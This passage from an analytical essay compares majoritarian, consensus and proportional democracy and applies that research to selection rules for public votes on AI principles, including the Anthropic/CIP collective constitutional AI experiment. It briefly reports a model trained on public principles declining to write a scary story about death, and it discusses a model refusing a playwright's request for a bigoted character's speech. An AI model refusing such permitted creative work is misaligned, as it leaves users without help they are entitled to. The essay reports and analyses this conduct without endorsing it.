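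Studies of ethnic minorities are less encouraging about proportional systems. In *A Closer Look at the Limits of Consociationalism*, Wilson (2019) cites research finding that proportional and parliamentary systems did not necessarily lead to greater representation of ethnic groups. He also cites Pippa Norris, who found no evidence that minorities under proportional party-list systems were more supportive of the political system.

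Lijphart accepts that majoritarian democracy makes governments more accountable in countries with almost pure two-party competition, such as Barbados. In Britain, however, most voters chose other parties every time a government won re-election after 1945.

### Deficits and other contrary findings

The main evidence for majoritarian elections concerns public finances. In *The Economic Effects of Constitutions*, a study of 85 democracies in the 1990s, Persson and Tabellini found that proportional elections led to more government spending and larger budget deficits. Blume, Müller and colleagues (2007), in a replication with the same main title, reported that deficits were smaller by about 1 to 2% of GDP in countries with majoritarian elections. One possible reason is that coalition parties have different supporters to satisfy and can agree most easily by spending money on all of them.

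Blume and colleagues extended Persson and Tabellini's data to as many as 116 countries. The estimated effects of presidential government almost disappeared, but those of electoral systems on public finances largely held up. Blume and colleagues also found less abuse of office for private gain under majoritarian elections, which is hard to reconcile with Lijphart's results on corruption. However, majoritarian countries had lower output per worker.

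Alesina and Perotti argue that the governments typical of countries with proportional elections tend to delay correcting their finances, so public debt builds up faster.

Lijphart's own estimate favors consensus democracies on budgets, but it is too imprecise to contradict these findings. He estimates that from 2003 to 2007 the average consensus democracy had a budget balance one point better than the average majoritarian democracy, with a 95% confidence interval from about one point worse to three points better. That interval includes a disadvantage at the lower end of Persson and Tabellini's range.

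The two studies also compare different things. Persson and Tabellini looked at the electoral system by itself, whereas Lijphart combined elections with four other features. Proportional elections could cause the deficits, and other parts of consensus democracy, such as coordinated bargaining with employers and unions, could offset them.

### Why causes are hard to establish

In *Introduction and overview*, the opening chapter of their book, Persson and Tabellini report that a democracy's history, geography and culture partly predict its institutions. This raises the problem of confounding, because the same factors can affect both a country's institutions and how well it is governed. Denmark, Finland and Switzerland have the highest scores for government effectiveness in Lijphart's sample. They share power, but they may also have long traditions of compromise and honest administration that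 would produce good government under other rules. Controlling for development and population doesn't remove influences like these.

The best remedy would be to compare the same countries before and after a change of system. Persson and Tabellini found too few major constitutional reforms among democracies to do this, so they relied on differences between countries. They used several statistical techniques to make the comparison fairer, such as matching similar countries with different institutions. Acemoglu (2005) reviewed their book in *Constitutions, Politics and Economics*. In a passage that Blume and colleagues quote, he objects that social factors shape political institutions and that the analysis does not fully control for them. Blume and colleagues added 31 countries, which makes the pattern more reliable but does not answer this objection.

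With so few countries, researchers also cannot control for many factors at once. Neighbours such as Denmark and Sweden share so much history that they provide less information than two unrelated countries would.

Lijphart's sample of 36 democracies is small enough for one country to affect the results a great deal. He excluded Israel from the comparisons of inflation and political stability as an extreme outlier. Its inflation was almost 400% in 1984, and its stability rating is the worst in the sample. He had statistical reasons for the exclusion, but it makes consensus democracy look better, because Israel is among the most consensual of the 36 on the joint-power dimension. He also excluded the United Kingdom from three comparisons of violence, largely because of Northern Ireland. That probably makes majoritarian democracy look better, since he treats the United Kingdom as a model of majority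 rule.

### Stable cabinets and stable policies

Cabinets in consensus democracies have shorter lives on average, as Taagepera's rule about the number of parties would suggest. Critics often call proportional representation unstable, and in this sense they are right. Lijphart counts the shorter lives partly as an advantage, since they show that changing the government is easier. But usually only some of the parties change, so a new cabinet may continue much of what the old one was doing.

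Policy can be steadier under coalition governments even though they don't last as long. S. E. Finer, whom Lijphart cites, argued in 1975 that managing an economy takes a steady hand more than a strong one, and that coalitions are better at keeping policy near the centre. Lijphart did not measure how often policies changed. His inflation results are consistent with Finer's argument, but many other things affect inflation.

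In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis gives the standard explanation of why some systems change policy less than others. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. It can be an institution, such as a second chamber, or a party whose support a coalition needs. A new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing one, so adding a veto player can reduce the number of possible changes but never increase it.

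Suppose that policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, each veto player prefers policies closer to its own position, and the existing policy is at 70. A player at 40 is 30 points from the existing policy, so it accepts any change to a position between 10 and 70.

| Positions of the veto players | Changes that all of them prefer to the policy at 70 |
|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | Between 10 and 70 |
| 20, 30 and 40 | Between 10 and 70 |
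| 20, 40 and 60 | Between 50 and 70 |
| 20, 40, 60 and 80 | None |

Adding a veto player at 30 makes no difference, because it accepts anything that the players at 20 and 40 both accept. Adding one at 80 blocks every change, because it wants to move up the scale and all the others want to move down. The effect of a veto depends on how far its holder is from the other players as well as on how many players there are.

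Tsebelis also links stable policy to short-lived governments. When veto players cannot agree on how to respond to a crisis, the policy stays in place and the cabinet may fall.

The argument does not imply that stable policies are good, since a veto protects bad laws as well as good ones. The chapter *Introduction and overview* describes such a pattern in proportional and parliamentary democracies, where public spending rose as a share of GDP during recessions and did not fall again in good times. This may be because each new programme had a defender in the coalition, but Persson and Tabellini did not test that explanation.

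McGann and Latner, who see consensus democracy as a flexible form of majority rule, would object to treating coalition parties as permanent veto players. The other parties can replace a partner that blocks too much, so its veto lasts only as long as the coalition does. But no new coalition can use an ordinary vote to remove a veto written into a constitution.

### Civil peace

Lijphart's results on violence are stronger than most of his results on economic policy. He controlled for social divisions as well as development and population. The average consensus democracy scored almost 0.4 points higher on the Worldwide Governance Indicators' scale for political stability and absence of violence, with a t-value of 3.36. Consensus democracies also did better on four other measures of violence or conflict risk. He warns that the counts of riots, attacks and similar events are less reliable than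 the expert ratings.

His 36 countries include few that had recently been through a civil war, so researchers who study power-sharing usually use other samples. Wilson studied a large sample of countries from 1900 to 2000 and found that the effect of institutions seemed to depend on ethnic diversity. Proportional representation and parliamentary government were associated with a higher risk of civil conflict in moderately diverse countries but a lower risk in the most diverse ones. Federalism was associated with a higher risk in highly diverse countries.

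Wilson explains this by polarisation, which is strongest when a society consists of two large groups. In a very diverse country, no minority is big enough to challenge the majority by itself. Earlier research by Joel Selway and Kharis Templeman found that proportional representation and parliamentary government increased the risk of conflict in more diverse countries. Wilson thinks they missed the pattern because they modelled the effect as changing steadily with diversity. If he is right, proportional representation is least promising in a society divided like groups A and B, with 60 and 40 members.

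### Guaranteed shares and limits on power

*Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) examines which kinds of power-sharing help democracies last. Its data cover 180 countries from 1975 to 2010 and record 19 institutions of three types. Inclusive institutions guarantee groups a role in central government, dispersive ones give power to regions, and constraining ones limit what anyone in power can do.

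Graham and colleagues used each democracy's institutions in one year to predict whether the country would still be a democracy five years later. They controlled for income, growth, ethnic diversity, past breakdowns and other factors. The table shows the estimated effect of raising each type of power-sharing by one standard deviation.

| Type | Examples | Chance of survival within ten years after a civil war | Chance of survival otherwise |
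|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Reserved seats, compulsory grand coalitions, mutual vetoes | 14.5% higher | No clear effect |
| Dispersive | Regional elections, taxes and police | 39% lower | No clear effect |
| Constraining | Judicial review, secure tenure for judges, religious freedom | 12.5% higher | Higher |

Constraints and guaranteed shares have about the same estimated effect in post-war countries, although constraints are often described as more reliable after a conflict. Constraints are more reliable in that they also help elsewhere. Graham and colleagues tested ten sets of vulnerable countries, including poor ones, ethnically diverse ones and those that had recently had an economic crisis. Constraints improved democracy's chance of survival in all ten, while guaranteed shares helped in most but had a negative effect in young democracies.

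Their explanation is that both institutions reassure people who lose an election, but guaranteed shares also make it harder for voters to remove leaders, who know in advance that they will be in government, and harder for new parties to get in. After a war, the reassurance may outweigh these drawbacks, because the losers might otherwise start fighting again.

The post-war estimates depend on few cases, since only 22 periods of democracy in the data followed a civil war. The researchers also mostly recorded formal rules, which governments do not always obey. The constraining type includes bans on ethnic parties, which protect a minority only if it does not need its own party.

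These results are compatible with Lijphart's finding that divided power, which includes judicial review, makes almost no difference, because he studied only long-lasting democracies. If independent courts help some democracies avoid collapse, a comparison of countries that never collapsed will not show it.

### Fifty years of research

*What Do We Know about Power Sharing after 50 Years?* (Farag, Jung and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest summary of research on power-sharing, covering 373 articles published between 1969 and 2018. Of these, 229 reported positive effects, 45 negative effects and 19 a mixture. Another 78 reported no effects, but most of them were about other questions, such as why countries adopt power-sharing. Excluding those 78, almost four-fifths of the articles reported positive effects.

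That proportion exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Only 50 articles used quantitative methods, and 245 studied a single country. Northern Ireland was the subject of 81 articles, so its peace process counts many times over. The results also differ between countries, as some of the figures show:

| Country | Positive findings | Negative findings | No effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | 50 | 4 | 20 |
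| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 22 | 12 | 7 |
| Belgium | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Lebanon | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Kenya | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Farag and colleagues warn that journals may be more willing to publish positive findings. They also conclude that power-sharing arrangements after a conflict keep the peace in the short term but have more negative effects later. This fits the finding that guaranteed shares helped democracies survive mainly in the years after a war.

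Their review casts some doubt on Lijphart's preference for letting groups define themselves through elections. Results were mixed both in countries whose constitutions name the groups and in countries that leave this to voters. Iraq has no fixed quotas in its legislature or government, yet only one of the seven findings about it was positive. Belgium fixes the balance between its language groups and has one of the best records.

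### Predictions for selection rules

The trade-offs between kinds of democracy suggest how different selection rules will affect the result of a consultation. In the example with groups A and B, each of three lists has an advantage that the other two lack.

| List | Rule that selects it | Average number of selected statements a participant approves | Unrepresented participants | Lowest approval of any selected statement within a group |
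|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A | Total approval | 3.0 | 40 | 0% |
| 5 shared | Group-informed consensus or max-min agreement | 2.75 | 45 | 55% |
| 3 A, 2 B | Proportional approval voting | 2.6 | 0 | 0% |

With real votes, the differences should go in the following directions:

1. Total-approval selection will produce the highest average approval. Its list will also be the most repetitive, in the sense that the same people approve one statement after another. Unrepresented participants will come mainly from the smaller groups.
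2. Group-informed consensus and max-min agreement will select statements that are acceptable in every group, but will leave out many of those that matter most to one group. To test this, researchers could count how many of each group's most popular statements appear on the list. In the example, the shared list contains none of either group's top five.
3. Rules based on quotas will leave few participants unrepresented. They will also admit more statements that another group rejects, including pairs of principles that conflict.
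4. If a statement must reach a fixed approval rate in every group, fewer statements will pass as the number of groups with a veto rises.

Parts of these predictions are true by definition. Total-approval selection always has the highest average approval, so votes can only show how large its advantage is. The number of unrepresented participants is more informative. If total approval left no more people unrepresented than a quota rule did, the worry that it shuts out minorities would be unfounded for that consultation, probably because different majorities supported different statements.

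Testing the third prediction requires counting votes against a statement separately from passes, because only votes against it are a sign of conflict. Two principles can also conflict when the same people approve both, so someone has to read the principles too.

A fair test of majoritarian, consensus and proportional rules needs a divisive subject and a short list of principles. Otherwise the rules are likely to leave similar numbers of people unrepresented.

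The fourth prediction depends on how similarly the groups vote. Suppose 60% of the statements reach the required approval rate in each group. If the groups' judgments are unrelated, 36% of the statements will pass with two groups, about 22% with three and 13% with four. If the groups all accept the same statements, 60% will pass however many groups there are. Tsebelis's argument implies that in real consultations the number of passing statements will drop sharply when a new group votes very differently from the others, but much less when it votes like an existing one.

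## Whether findings about countries apply to lists of principles

The case for learning from countries is an argument from analogy:

1. A selection rule counts votes in the same way as a political institution.
2. The institution's effects come from the way it counts votes.
3. The selection rule will therefore have similar effects.

Proportional approval voting sometimes counts votes exactly as the D'Hondt method does, and selecting statements by total approval is close to the block vote but not identical. Many participants approve statements from several groups, and no ordinary party election matches that case exactly. The counting is still similar enough that the argument depends mainly on whether the effects found in countries come from how votes are counted.

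### A parliament that never meets

Suppose a country elects a parliament by proportional representation, but its members never meet. The seats would still match the votes just as closely, but no coalition would form, no one would amend a bill, and voters would have no government to remove. Any remaining effects would come only from how the votes were counted.

| Claim about countries | Source of the effect | Present in a single vote on statements? |
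|---|---|---|
| A majority can win every seat under the block vote | Counting | Yes |
| More seats per district bring closer proportionality | Counting | Yes |
| Plurality elections leave few parties | Counting, and the reactions of voters and politicians | Partly |
| Coalitions keep policy near the centre | Bargaining between parties | No |
| An excluded faction can break up the ruling coalition | Bargaining and repeated votes | No |
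| Voters can punish bad decisions | Repeated elections and clear responsibility | No |
| Guaranteed shares help democracies survive after a civil war | A continuing role in government | No |

Proportional counting leads to bargaining in parliament, as a defender of the analogy could point out, but only because a law needs more than half the votes and parties without a majority have to negotiate. A principle needs no further support once it is on the list, so proportional counting does not create the same need to negotiate.

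Lijphart's results are especially hard to transfer, because his joint-power scores combine elections with four other features of government. His estimates therefore can't show how much of the lower inflation in consensus democracies is due to proportional elections. The main objections to proportional representation also don't transfer, because they concern slow coalition talks and budget deficits, which a list of principles can't have.

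The predictions about selection rules apply to lists of principles because they concern only which statements win and who approves them. A claim that a proportional list would make a model's behaviour more moderate or more stable would need separate evidence.

Three members of a parliament can outvote two, but on a list of principles, two B statements that prohibit something could restrict the model more than three A statements about its tone.

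### One conflict from the vote to the chatbot

The organisers' seed statements for the experiment by Anthropic and CIP already contained a conflict between free expression and preventing offence. One was that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful or offensive. Another was "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." If a user later asks the model to write a speech for a bigoted character in a play, the first statement is a reason to write it and the second is a reason to refuse or tone it down.

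Participants could not settle the conflict between the two statements because they voted on each one separately. Someone who approved both might have wanted an exception for fiction, or might not have noticed the conflict. The moderators' criteria did not cover contradictions.

Group-informed consensus then removed part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues' final list has 75 principles, including one against racist and sexist responses, but none mentions free speech or censorship. One principle, however, favours the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", which supports writing the speech.

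In another case, two opposing statements both scored too low to be included, because neither had enough agreement across the groups. One put the common good above individual preferences, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out makes the list more consistent, but it gives the model no instruction on the question. When a parliament can't agree on a new law, the old one stays in force, whereas the model has to rely on whatever it learned elsewhere in its training. A proportional rule would be more likely to select both statements, since each would need only its own supporters.

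The step most like a committee stage was the merging of statements. Three people independently combined similar statements, then resolved their differences by consensus. They merged the statement about racist and sexist remarks with two similar ones, but their task was to remove repetition, so they had no mandate to write an exception for fiction.

Rewording then turned a prohibition ("should not") into an instruction to choose the response that "least encourages racism or sexism". That response could still be somewhat offensive if the alternative is worse.

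No one voted on how much weight training gave each side. Constitutional AI uses principles from the list to compare responses. At least four of the 75 principles discourage hateful, racist or bigoted responses, while one favours an unfiltered conversation. If training used every principle equally often, it would apply those four together four times as often as the one on the other side. Huang and colleagues had merged duplicates to avoid giving ideas extra weight, but overlapping principles remained. They also used harmful prompts in training, and caution is more often appropriate for those than for a playwright's request.

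When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined, whereas the one trained on Anthropic's principles wrote the story. The public list tells the model to be creative and as helpful as possible, but also to choose the least scary response, and participants had supported all three principles without ever choosing between them. The last principle probably explains the refusal, though one example cannot prove it.

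A parliament could have handled the playwright's request by passing a law with an exception for fiction. Courts could then have applied the law to unclear cases, and a later parliament could have changed it. Moats and Ganguly quote Carl Miller, who worked on one of the OpenAI-funded projects and thinks principles are a good starting point for discussion but inadequate for making policy. Huang and colleagues also conclude that trade-offs between principles need much more human input.

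The public can read and debate a written constitution, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* counts as an advantage over training on ratings. But when two principles conflict, people can read both without learning which one will prevail.

### Negotiation after the vote

A developer could send the selected statements to a deliberative body before training a model on them. Its members could add conditions and exceptions. They might agree, for example, that the model may write offensive dialogue for a play but should not insult a user. A group could also give up one principle in return for another it cared about more.

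Common Ground, one of the OpenAI-funded teams, has tried a small version of this. According to Moats and Ganguly, it put participants into AI-moderated video calls, where groups of three or four decided on principles together. Participants seemed to enjoy the discussions and said they had learned from them. This suggests that such meetings are feasible, but it doesn't show that they can resolve a serious conflict.

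The body also needs a voting rule. If it had five members in proportion to groups A and B, the three from A could outvote the two from B whenever the groups' principles conflicted. This could make the two places that proportional selection gave B on the list worthless. Requiring a majority from each group would prevent this. But if the members then failed to agree, the model would again have to resolve the conflict, and whichever side preferred its usual behaviour would have little reason to compromise.

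The strongest objection is that these negotiators would have no clear authority. Opinion groups don't elect leaders, and approving a statement does not authorise anyone to give it up in a negotiation. The organisers could partly answer this objection by asking the original participants to approve or reject the negotiated text as a whole. Common Ground warned against giving the public complete control, because people cannot be expected to know much about both AI and government.

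Bachmann and colleagues suggest a different task for a council. Someone must decide how much weight each group of stakeholders should have, and they propose that a deliberative council could do so with advice from experts. Setting the weights before anyone knows which statements will win would at least make it harder to choose weights that produce a particular result.

### Revision and amendment

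Repeating the consultation every year or two would restore something like regular elections. Participants could see how the model had treated the playwright and vote on that behaviour, which is easier to judge than an abstract principle. Moats and Ganguly report that OpenAI's call for proposals left open the possibility that public feedback would one day be binding and that OpenAI would regularly use it to adjust its models.

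Revision helps a minority only if the majority can change, as McGann's defence of majority rule assumes. Revision can also change the list when public opinion has not changed. Suppose that the public splits 50.5% to 49.5%, each side approves only its own statements, and each round uses a new random sample of 1,000 people. The smaller side will outnumber the larger one in more than a third of the samples. When this happens, total-approval selection would replace all five of the larger side's principles, whereas proportional approval voting would replace only one, giving the smaller side three principles instead of two.

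*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds the same sensitivity in methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons of responses. When two groups are almost equal in size, two standard methods make the model always give the response that the slightly larger group prefers, so a tiny shift in numbers reverses the result.

An amendment threshold would make the list more stable. If removing a principle required the votes of two-thirds of 100 participants, the 60 members of A would need seven votes from B to remove a B statement. A compromise would also be safer, because a narrow majority could not undo it in the next round.

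The same threshold would protect the first list even if it was unfair. If total approval had already given A all five places, B's 40 members would need 27 votes from A to remove any of A's principles. A threshold therefore makes more sense for a list that is already proportional or negotiated. Even then, early lists will contain mistakes, because participants vote before they have seen how a model applies the principles. A developer could reasonably allow a round or two of ordinary revision before making changes harder. The threshold would not bind a developer that could still rewrite the list itself.

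### Different models for different communities

Group autonomy avoids some conflicts by letting each group decide for itself. For AI, this could mean that one model writes the bigoted character's speech, another declines, and each community chooses between them.

Moats and Ganguly criticise the assumption that public participation has to be about a single general model. One of the OpenAI-funded teams, Ubuntu-AI, worked with artists in Africa on an image generator that could trace its outputs to individual artists and credit or pay them. Moats and Ganguly held a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata. They had expected the teachers to worry about cultural stereotypes, but one was more concerned that students would learn to predict the questions if teachers across the country used ChatGPT to write quizzes. That concern might never have come up in a national vote on general principles.

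Autonomy works best when a choice affects only the community that makes it, as with the reading level of a school's chatbot. Offensive speech often affects people outside the community. If one community's model writes insults about members of another, the second community gains little from having a more careful model of its own. A federal arrangement could use a common list of principles for such cases and local principles for everything else, though someone would have to decide what goes on the common list. Many people also belong to several communities, or to none that could run a model.

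Kim and colleagues propose a way to reflect several groups in one model. The model is meant to give each group's favourite response with a probability related to the group's size. The method estimates these sizes from comparisons between responses, without data on who belongs to which group. Different populations can produce identical comparisons, so the method cannot recover the exact sizes and guarantees each group only a certain fraction of its proportional share.

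This would be a poor way to settle the playwright's request. Suppose that A's 60 members want the model to write the speech, B's 40 members want it to refuse, and the model writes it 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. If everyone made the request once, only 52% would get the response their group prefers (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% under majority rule and 100% with a separate model for each group. B's protection would also be weak, because a user who made three independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of getting the speech. Proportional responses suit questions with several acceptable answers much better than they suit prohibitions.

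### Governing through communities

Mei and Broyde (2025), two legal scholars at Emory University, propose a more literal use of consociation in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*. They draw on Johannes Althusius, an early seventeenth-century thinker who described political society as a union of communities. They want tribal governments, municipalities, tenant councils and unions in the United States to have the authority to accept or reject AI systems within their own domains. The federal government could encourage states to adopt a system but could not force them to.

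Mei and Broyde use public housing as one example. They argue that because federal rules already recognise resident councils as tenants' representatives, the councils should help shape AI systems that screen tenants or allocate repairs, and should sometimes be able to veto these systems.

A vote on statements counts each participant once and produces one list for everyone. Under this proposal, a community acts through its representatives, and its authority does not depend on how many members it has. The representatives can attach conditions, negotiate and later withdraw their consent, so the proposal allows bargaining that a one-off vote does not. Communities can also decide whether to use AI at all. Bachmann and colleagues place that decision at the start of AI development, well before anyone drafts principles for a model's behaviour.

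The proposal again raises the problem of deciding which groups count. Mei and Broyde themselves ask why some institutions should have standing when others, such as churches and school boards, might not. They also leave open what happens if one municipality refuses a system that the state's police already use.

A community's autonomy can harm its own members. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a woman challenged her tribe's membership rule, which admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. The US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not overturn the rule under the Indian Civil Rights Act. Mei and Broyde cite the case to support tribal control over AI in internal matters, including enrolment, so a tribe's software could apply the same kind of rule. They also propose an individual right to resist illegitimate power, but describe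 it as less developed than the rest of their proposal.

Most of their examples involve AI that a public body or employer uses on people within an identifiable community. A tenant council could consent to a housing chatbot on the condition that it never insults tenants, and withdraw its consent if it did. No council or union has comparable authority over a general-purpose chatbot that people use at home.

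## What the selection rules do with real votes

Anyone with a full table of votes can run several selection rules on it and compare the lists they produce. Hafid and colleagues did this with votes on opinions about protest. The experiment by Anthropic and CIP, the main public vote on AI principles, used only one rule, but its published figures limit how different another rule's list could have been.

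### Six questions about protest

The US data come from Remesh, a platform where people answer a question in their own words and then vote on a few of each other's answers. The participants were representative samples of the US public.

| Question | Participants | Opinions | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| How has your experience of protests influenced your view of the right to assemble? | 105 | 105 | Controversial |
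| What makes a protest appropriate? | 307 | 306 | Controversial |
| What makes a protest inappropriate? | 306 | 299 | Consensual |
| Why have you not attended a protest? | 201 | 201 | Consensual |
| How could inappropriate protests be restricted? | 303 | 299 | Consensual |
| How could appropriate protests be protected? | 305 | 302 | Consensual |

To classify a question, Hafid and colleagues selected five opinions at random and measured the share of participants who approved none of them. They called the question consensual if that share was below 5% and controversial if it was above 20%. If approvals were independent of one another, these limits would correspond to average approval rates of about 45% and 28%.

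A question can therefore count as controversial without dividing people into opposing camps. The question about personal experience may be one, just because people hesitate to approve an account of someone else's life.

Most of the votes in the analysis are predictions. A table with 300 participants and 300 opinions has 90,000 cells, but each person voted on only a few opinions. Remesh estimates probabilities for the missing votes with a model based on the opinions' wording and the patterns in the votes. Hafid and colleagues converted these probabilities into approvals or non-approvals using a 50% cutoff.

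They compared these rules:

| Rule | How it fills the list |
|---|---|
| Total approval | Takes the opinions with the most approvals |
| Max-min agreement | Ranks opinions by approval in the least favourable of five political groups |
| Diversity | Adds opinions so that every opinion left out has a similar one on the list |
| Justified representation | Adds opinions that a quota of still unrepresented people share, then fills the rest at random |
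| Balanced justified representation | Does the same, but assigns an equal number of people to each opinion |
| DiverseBJR, their own rule | Adds a preference for opinions with different supporters to the balanced rule |
| Random selection | Serves as a baseline, with 100 repetitions |

They also asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to pick representative opinions. It sometimes returned fewer than they asked for, so they left it out of the main comparison.

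### Five measures and their blind spots

The simplest of the five measures is the share of unrepresented participants. Hafid and colleagues also calculated this share within each of the five political groups and took the median. A rule could leave everyone in the two worst-off groups unrepresented without changing that median.

The consensus score is the highest approval rate that any selected opinion gets from the group that approves of it least. One widely acceptable opinion is therefore enough for a good score, even if some group rejects everything else on the list.

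The other two measures concern variety. The coverage gap is how differently people voted on the most neglected opinion and its closest match on the list. Redundancy is the share of selected opinions that nearly duplicate others, judged by who approves them. Hafid and colleagues' own rule treats two opinions as near-duplicates unless more than 80% of participants voted differently on them, so almost any pair would qualify. If the redundancy measure uses the same limit, it is a poor measure of repetition in the ordinary sense.

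### Results on short lists

On the controversial questions, the rules compared as follows:

| Measure | Total approval | Max-min agreement | Quota-based rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresented participants | As many as random selection, or more | Fewer than total approval | Usually the fewest on very short lists |
| Consensus | Similar to the quota-based rules | Highest, by design | Similar to total approval |
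| Coverage gap | Largest at most lengths | Generally smaller than total approval's | Generally smaller than total approval's |
| Redundancy | Higher | Higher | Lower on short lists |

No rule came first on every measure. DiverseBJR typically represented the most people when the list had two or three places. The diversity rule had the best coverage and the least redundancy, which it is directly designed to achieve, but it does not guarantee any group a place on the list.

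Choosing the most popular opinions represents no more people than choosing at random, probably because popular opinions tend to share supporters. After the first opinion, choosing by total approval keeps adding opinions supported by people who already have one on the list, while a random choice sometimes represents someone new. The example with groups A and B illustrates this weakness, and Hafid and colleagues found it in real votes.

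In the protest data, max-min agreement consistently left fewer people unrepresented than total approval did. In the example it left slightly more, because the same people approved every shared statement. Supporters of broadly acceptable opinions evidently overlap less in practice.

The quota-based rules lost part of their lead as lists grew. At moderate lengths, the diversity rule could represent more people than justified representation or its balanced version, probably because the quota procedures, as Hafid and colleagues programmed them, choose opinions at random once no quota of unrepresented people shares one. The diversity rule selects every opinion by a set criterion, as does proportional approval voting, which Hafid and colleagues did not test.

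On the consensual questions, every rule represented more people and the differences mattered less.

### The British replication

Hafid and colleagues repeated the analysis on data from the Habermas Machine study, in which every member of a group had rated all of the group's opinions, so no votes had to be predicted. The data covered nine questions on British public policy and 174 groups, each with exactly five people and five opinions. They counted "somewhat agree" or stronger as approval. They could not test max-min agreement or measure consensus, because the public data do not include political leanings.

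The main results held. With two or more places to fill, total approval represented fewer people than the other rules did, and it had more redundancy and worse coverage than the balanced rules.

When the list had only one place, total approval left the fewest participants unrepresented. This result, which Hafid and colleagues call unexpected, was certain because the unrepresented participants are exactly those who don't approve the one listed opinion, and total approval picks the opinion that most people approve. The quota for one place is the whole group, so the quota procedures choose at random unless an opinion has unanimous approval.

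With two places to fill, the quota rounds up to three of the five people. Once the procedure for justified representation has added an opinion that three people approve, at most two people remain, which is too few to claim the second place, so the procedure fills it at random. Surprisingly, the resulting pair still represented more people than the two most popular opinions did. Much of the benefit seems to come from not choosing a second opinion for the same people.

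Neither dataset closely resembles a consultation on AI principles. The US votes are mostly predictions, and the British groups are tiny. It is encouraging that both datasets support the same conclusion, but nobody used any of these lists to make a decision.

### What justified representation costs

Hafid and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Manon Revel and others, who found that justified representation, which gives minorities a place on the list, can in theory greatly reduce the list's total approval but in practice reduces it only a little. When Revel and her colleagues selected eight opinions, one or two were typically enough to satisfy the requirement, so the most popular opinions could fill the rest.

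Likewise, in the example with A and B, replacing one of the five A statements with a shared one is enough to satisfy justified representation, because the people still unrepresented are fewer than a quota.

| Requirement | List with the most approvals that meets it | Total approvals | Unrepresented participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 A | 300 | 40 |
| Justified representation | 4 A, 1 shared | 295 | 18 |
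| Extended justified representation | 3 A, 2 shared | 290 | 18 |
| Places in proportion to group size, with no shared statements | 3 A, 2 B | 260 | 0 |

Justified representation loses few approvals partly because it is a weak requirement. A list that represents everyone, with places in proportion to each group's size, loses 13% of the approvals here. Revel's finding is therefore a good answer to anyone who rejects minimum protection because it would lose too many approvals, but it doesn't show that full proportionality would lose as few.

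### The vote by 1,002 Americans

In the experiment by Anthropic and CIP, 1,002 US adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. That is a stricter requirement than having heard of ChatGPT, and it may have made the participants more alike.

The two opinion groups in the published figure have 708 and 386 members, which is 92 more people than the sample of 1,002. Huang and colleagues note in their first account of the experiment that the figure shows the raw data from before they removed invalid participants and statements. The reported average of 34 votes per person probably comes from the raw data too, since 38,252 votes divided among 1,002 people would be about 38 each.

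The participants agreed on most statements. Huang and colleagues measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the shares of votes that agreed and disagreed. A statement with 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing would score 0.25, which was the median. The median group-informed consensus was also high, at 0.70, which corresponds to about 84% approval in both groups. If approvals were independent, only about one person in 9,000 would approve none of five statements with that level of approval. By that standard, this vote showed far more consensus than the protest questions that Hafid and colleagues classed as consensual.

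Much of this agreement may be normal for Polis. Gelauff looked at 21,432 statements that at least ten people other than the author had voted on, and 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Some of those statements could have had less than 50% approval, because voters can also pass.

### Where total approval would have differed

The cutoff of 0.723 for group-informed consensus was just above the median score, so a large share of the 275 statements passed, though fewer than half.

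Total approval would have needed an adjustment because the average participant voted on only about an eighth of the statements. Counting approvals would favour statements that more people happened to see, so approval rates are a fairer basis.

The cutoff and the group sizes limit how much the lists could have differed. The larger group had about 65% of the participants and the smaller one 35%. If *a* and *b* are a statement's approval rates in the larger and smaller groups, its overall approval is about 0.65*a* + 0.35*b*, and its group-informed consensus is *a* × *b*.

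- The lowest overall approval that a selected statement could have is 82%, with 72.3% approval in the larger group and 100% in the smaller one.
- The highest overall approval that a rejected statement could have is just over 90%, with 100% approval in the larger group and slightly less than 72.3% in the smaller one.

A list of the same length chosen by total approval could therefore have differed only in statements with overall approval between 82% and 90%.

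| Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Overall approval | Group-informed consensus | Selected in the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | No |
| 84% | 90% | 86% | 0.76 | Yes |

Total approval ranks the first statement higher, but 70% of the smaller group also approve it. At worst, total approval could have selected a statement approved by everyone in the larger group and 49% of the smaller group. Group-informed consensus was used partly to protect against a tyranny of the majority, but there was almost no risk of that with these votes.

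The appendix of excluded statements supports this. Huang and colleagues give four examples of statements with low overall agreement, including "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Total approval would also have rejected all four. Their two examples of a lack of consensus across the groups are the opposing statements about the common good and individual liberty. Total approval would have selected both only if each had at least 82% approval, which would have required at least 64% of participants to approve two nearly opposite statements. It would almost certainly have left out at least one of them, and probably both.

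Most of the potentially controversial seed statements did not make it into the same list. Huang and colleagues marked eight of their 21 seeds as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a close counterpart among the 75 public principles Anthropic published. The list has no counterpart to the seeds about free speech, marginalised communities, historical injustices, non-Western perspectives or support for democracy, or to the two about individuals and the common good. At least nine of the other 13 seeds do have a counterpart.

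This pattern is expected from a rule that avoids division, but ranking by total approval might have produced nearly the same one. A seed that splits the public 60 to 40 ranks below one that 90% approve under either rule.

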